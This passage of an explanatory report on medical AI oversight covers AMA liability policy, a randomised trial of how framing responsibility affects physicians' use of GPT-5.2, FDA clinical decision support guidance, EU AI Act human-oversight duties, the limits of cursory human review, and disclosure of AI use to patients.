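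The American Medical Association adopted a policy on liability for AI in November 2026. It wants vendors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient, and hospitals or insurers to share that liability if they required the product's use. It also wants laws that protect physicians who decline to follow AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. There is a good case for holding vendors liable, since a vendor can fix a fault for every patient at once. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would reduce the pressure to defer to it, but blanket protection would also cover a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without considering it.

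### A trial of who bears responsibility

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, tested whether telling physicians who is responsible changes how well they use AI. They randomised 105 licensed physicians in China and analysed 96, or 24 per group. Each diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons and could revise their own answer. The groups differed in what the screen told them:

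- The full-responsibility group read that the physician was accountable for the result.
- The equal-responsibility group read that the physician and the AI's developers shared accountability equally.
- The dynamic group got a reminder of their responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.
- The control group got no such statement.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
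|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 15.0 points |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 19.3 points |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 4.0 points |

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more often than those in the other groups and revised more of their diagnoses. The two groups didn't differ significantly in these respects, yet the dynamic group was 22 points more accurate than the equal group. Its physicians may have been better at choosing when to switch. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the adoption and retention rates are unknown.

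Stating on the screen that the doctor was fully responsible made no detectable difference. This result is uncertain, but it is useful because courts commonly hold the doctor responsible. The equal-responsibility group's poor result suggests that sharing responsibility could make doctors less careful, but Liu and Wu didn't measure whether participants felt less responsible.

Nobody in the trial could be sued, so it tested prompts more than liability. The dynamic group's gain may have come from a well-timed request to think again, and such a prompt could lose its effect after many disagreements. The four-point gap is also small, given that luck alone can easily move a score on ten cases by ten points. Liu and Wu registered their plan before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards, and the journal's editor advises readers to assess the study's claims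 carefully. The trial justifies a larger one, but basing hospital policy on it would be premature.

### When the United States treats software as a device

US device law approaches human review through the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the subject. A program falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions, which the FDA (2026) sets out in the version of 29 January:

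1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

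Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its results. Regulation can also depend on a prediction's time frame. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

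The fourth condition has become easier to meet. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the software's general approach can now be enough if it lets the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should describe its data, validation and limitations in plain language. According to National Law Review, urgent use once made a program a device almost automatically. It no longer does, but the FDA still considers urgency and the level of automation when it assesses whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation.

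The condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. It doesn't require anyone to do the review, or evidence that clinicians who try can spot wrong advice. A written explanation could meet the condition and still mainly make doctors more willing to accept the advice, as in the earlier experiments.

The FDA may write separate rules for generative AI. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency's August discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk.

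### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

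These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

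Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course in evaluating AI critically and still followed planted errors. The article also doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what share of errors a reviewer should catch.

### Is "a human reviews it" a safeguard?

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI drafts treatment plans for 1,000 patients, and 20 of the plans contain a dangerous error. A doctor who spends three minutes on each plan takes 50 hours and catches 14 of the errors. One who spends 20 seconds on each takes less than six hours and catches four. In both cases the hospital can truthfully say that a doctor reviewed every plan, but the quick review leaves 16 patients at risk instead of six.

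More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the information needed to check a recommendation. In an example from the American Medical Association, a plausible recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify it. Triage software could also misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

A review of this kind can be worse than none, because it discourages others from fixing the problem. The developer can point to the doctor who had the final say, as in Alabama, and the hospital may see no need to test the software as strictly as it would test an autonomous system. If reviewers catch very few of the errors planted in a test, the hospital should give them more time and better information, or accept that the AI is in effect deciding alone and hold it to the standard for an autonomous system.

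### What patients want to know

In a US survey that Khullar and colleagues published in 2022, most respondents said it was important to be told if AI had played a part in their diagnosis or treatment.

But telling patients that AI was involved can reduce their trust. In 2024, Reis and colleagues showed people identical medical advice with different labels. Participants rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. The effect may be smaller for routine messages. In a 2025 study from Duke University, patients were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had written it, but most were satisfied either way. Having the physician assess the case first may help, as in the study of patient trust described earlier.

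A hospital that wants to keep patients' trust therefore has a reason not to tell them when it uses AI, which is an argument for requiring disclosure by law. Since 2025, California has required a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. That exemption makes sense if the professional reads carefully, but if they only glance at each message before approving it, the patient gets neither a proper check nor the notice.
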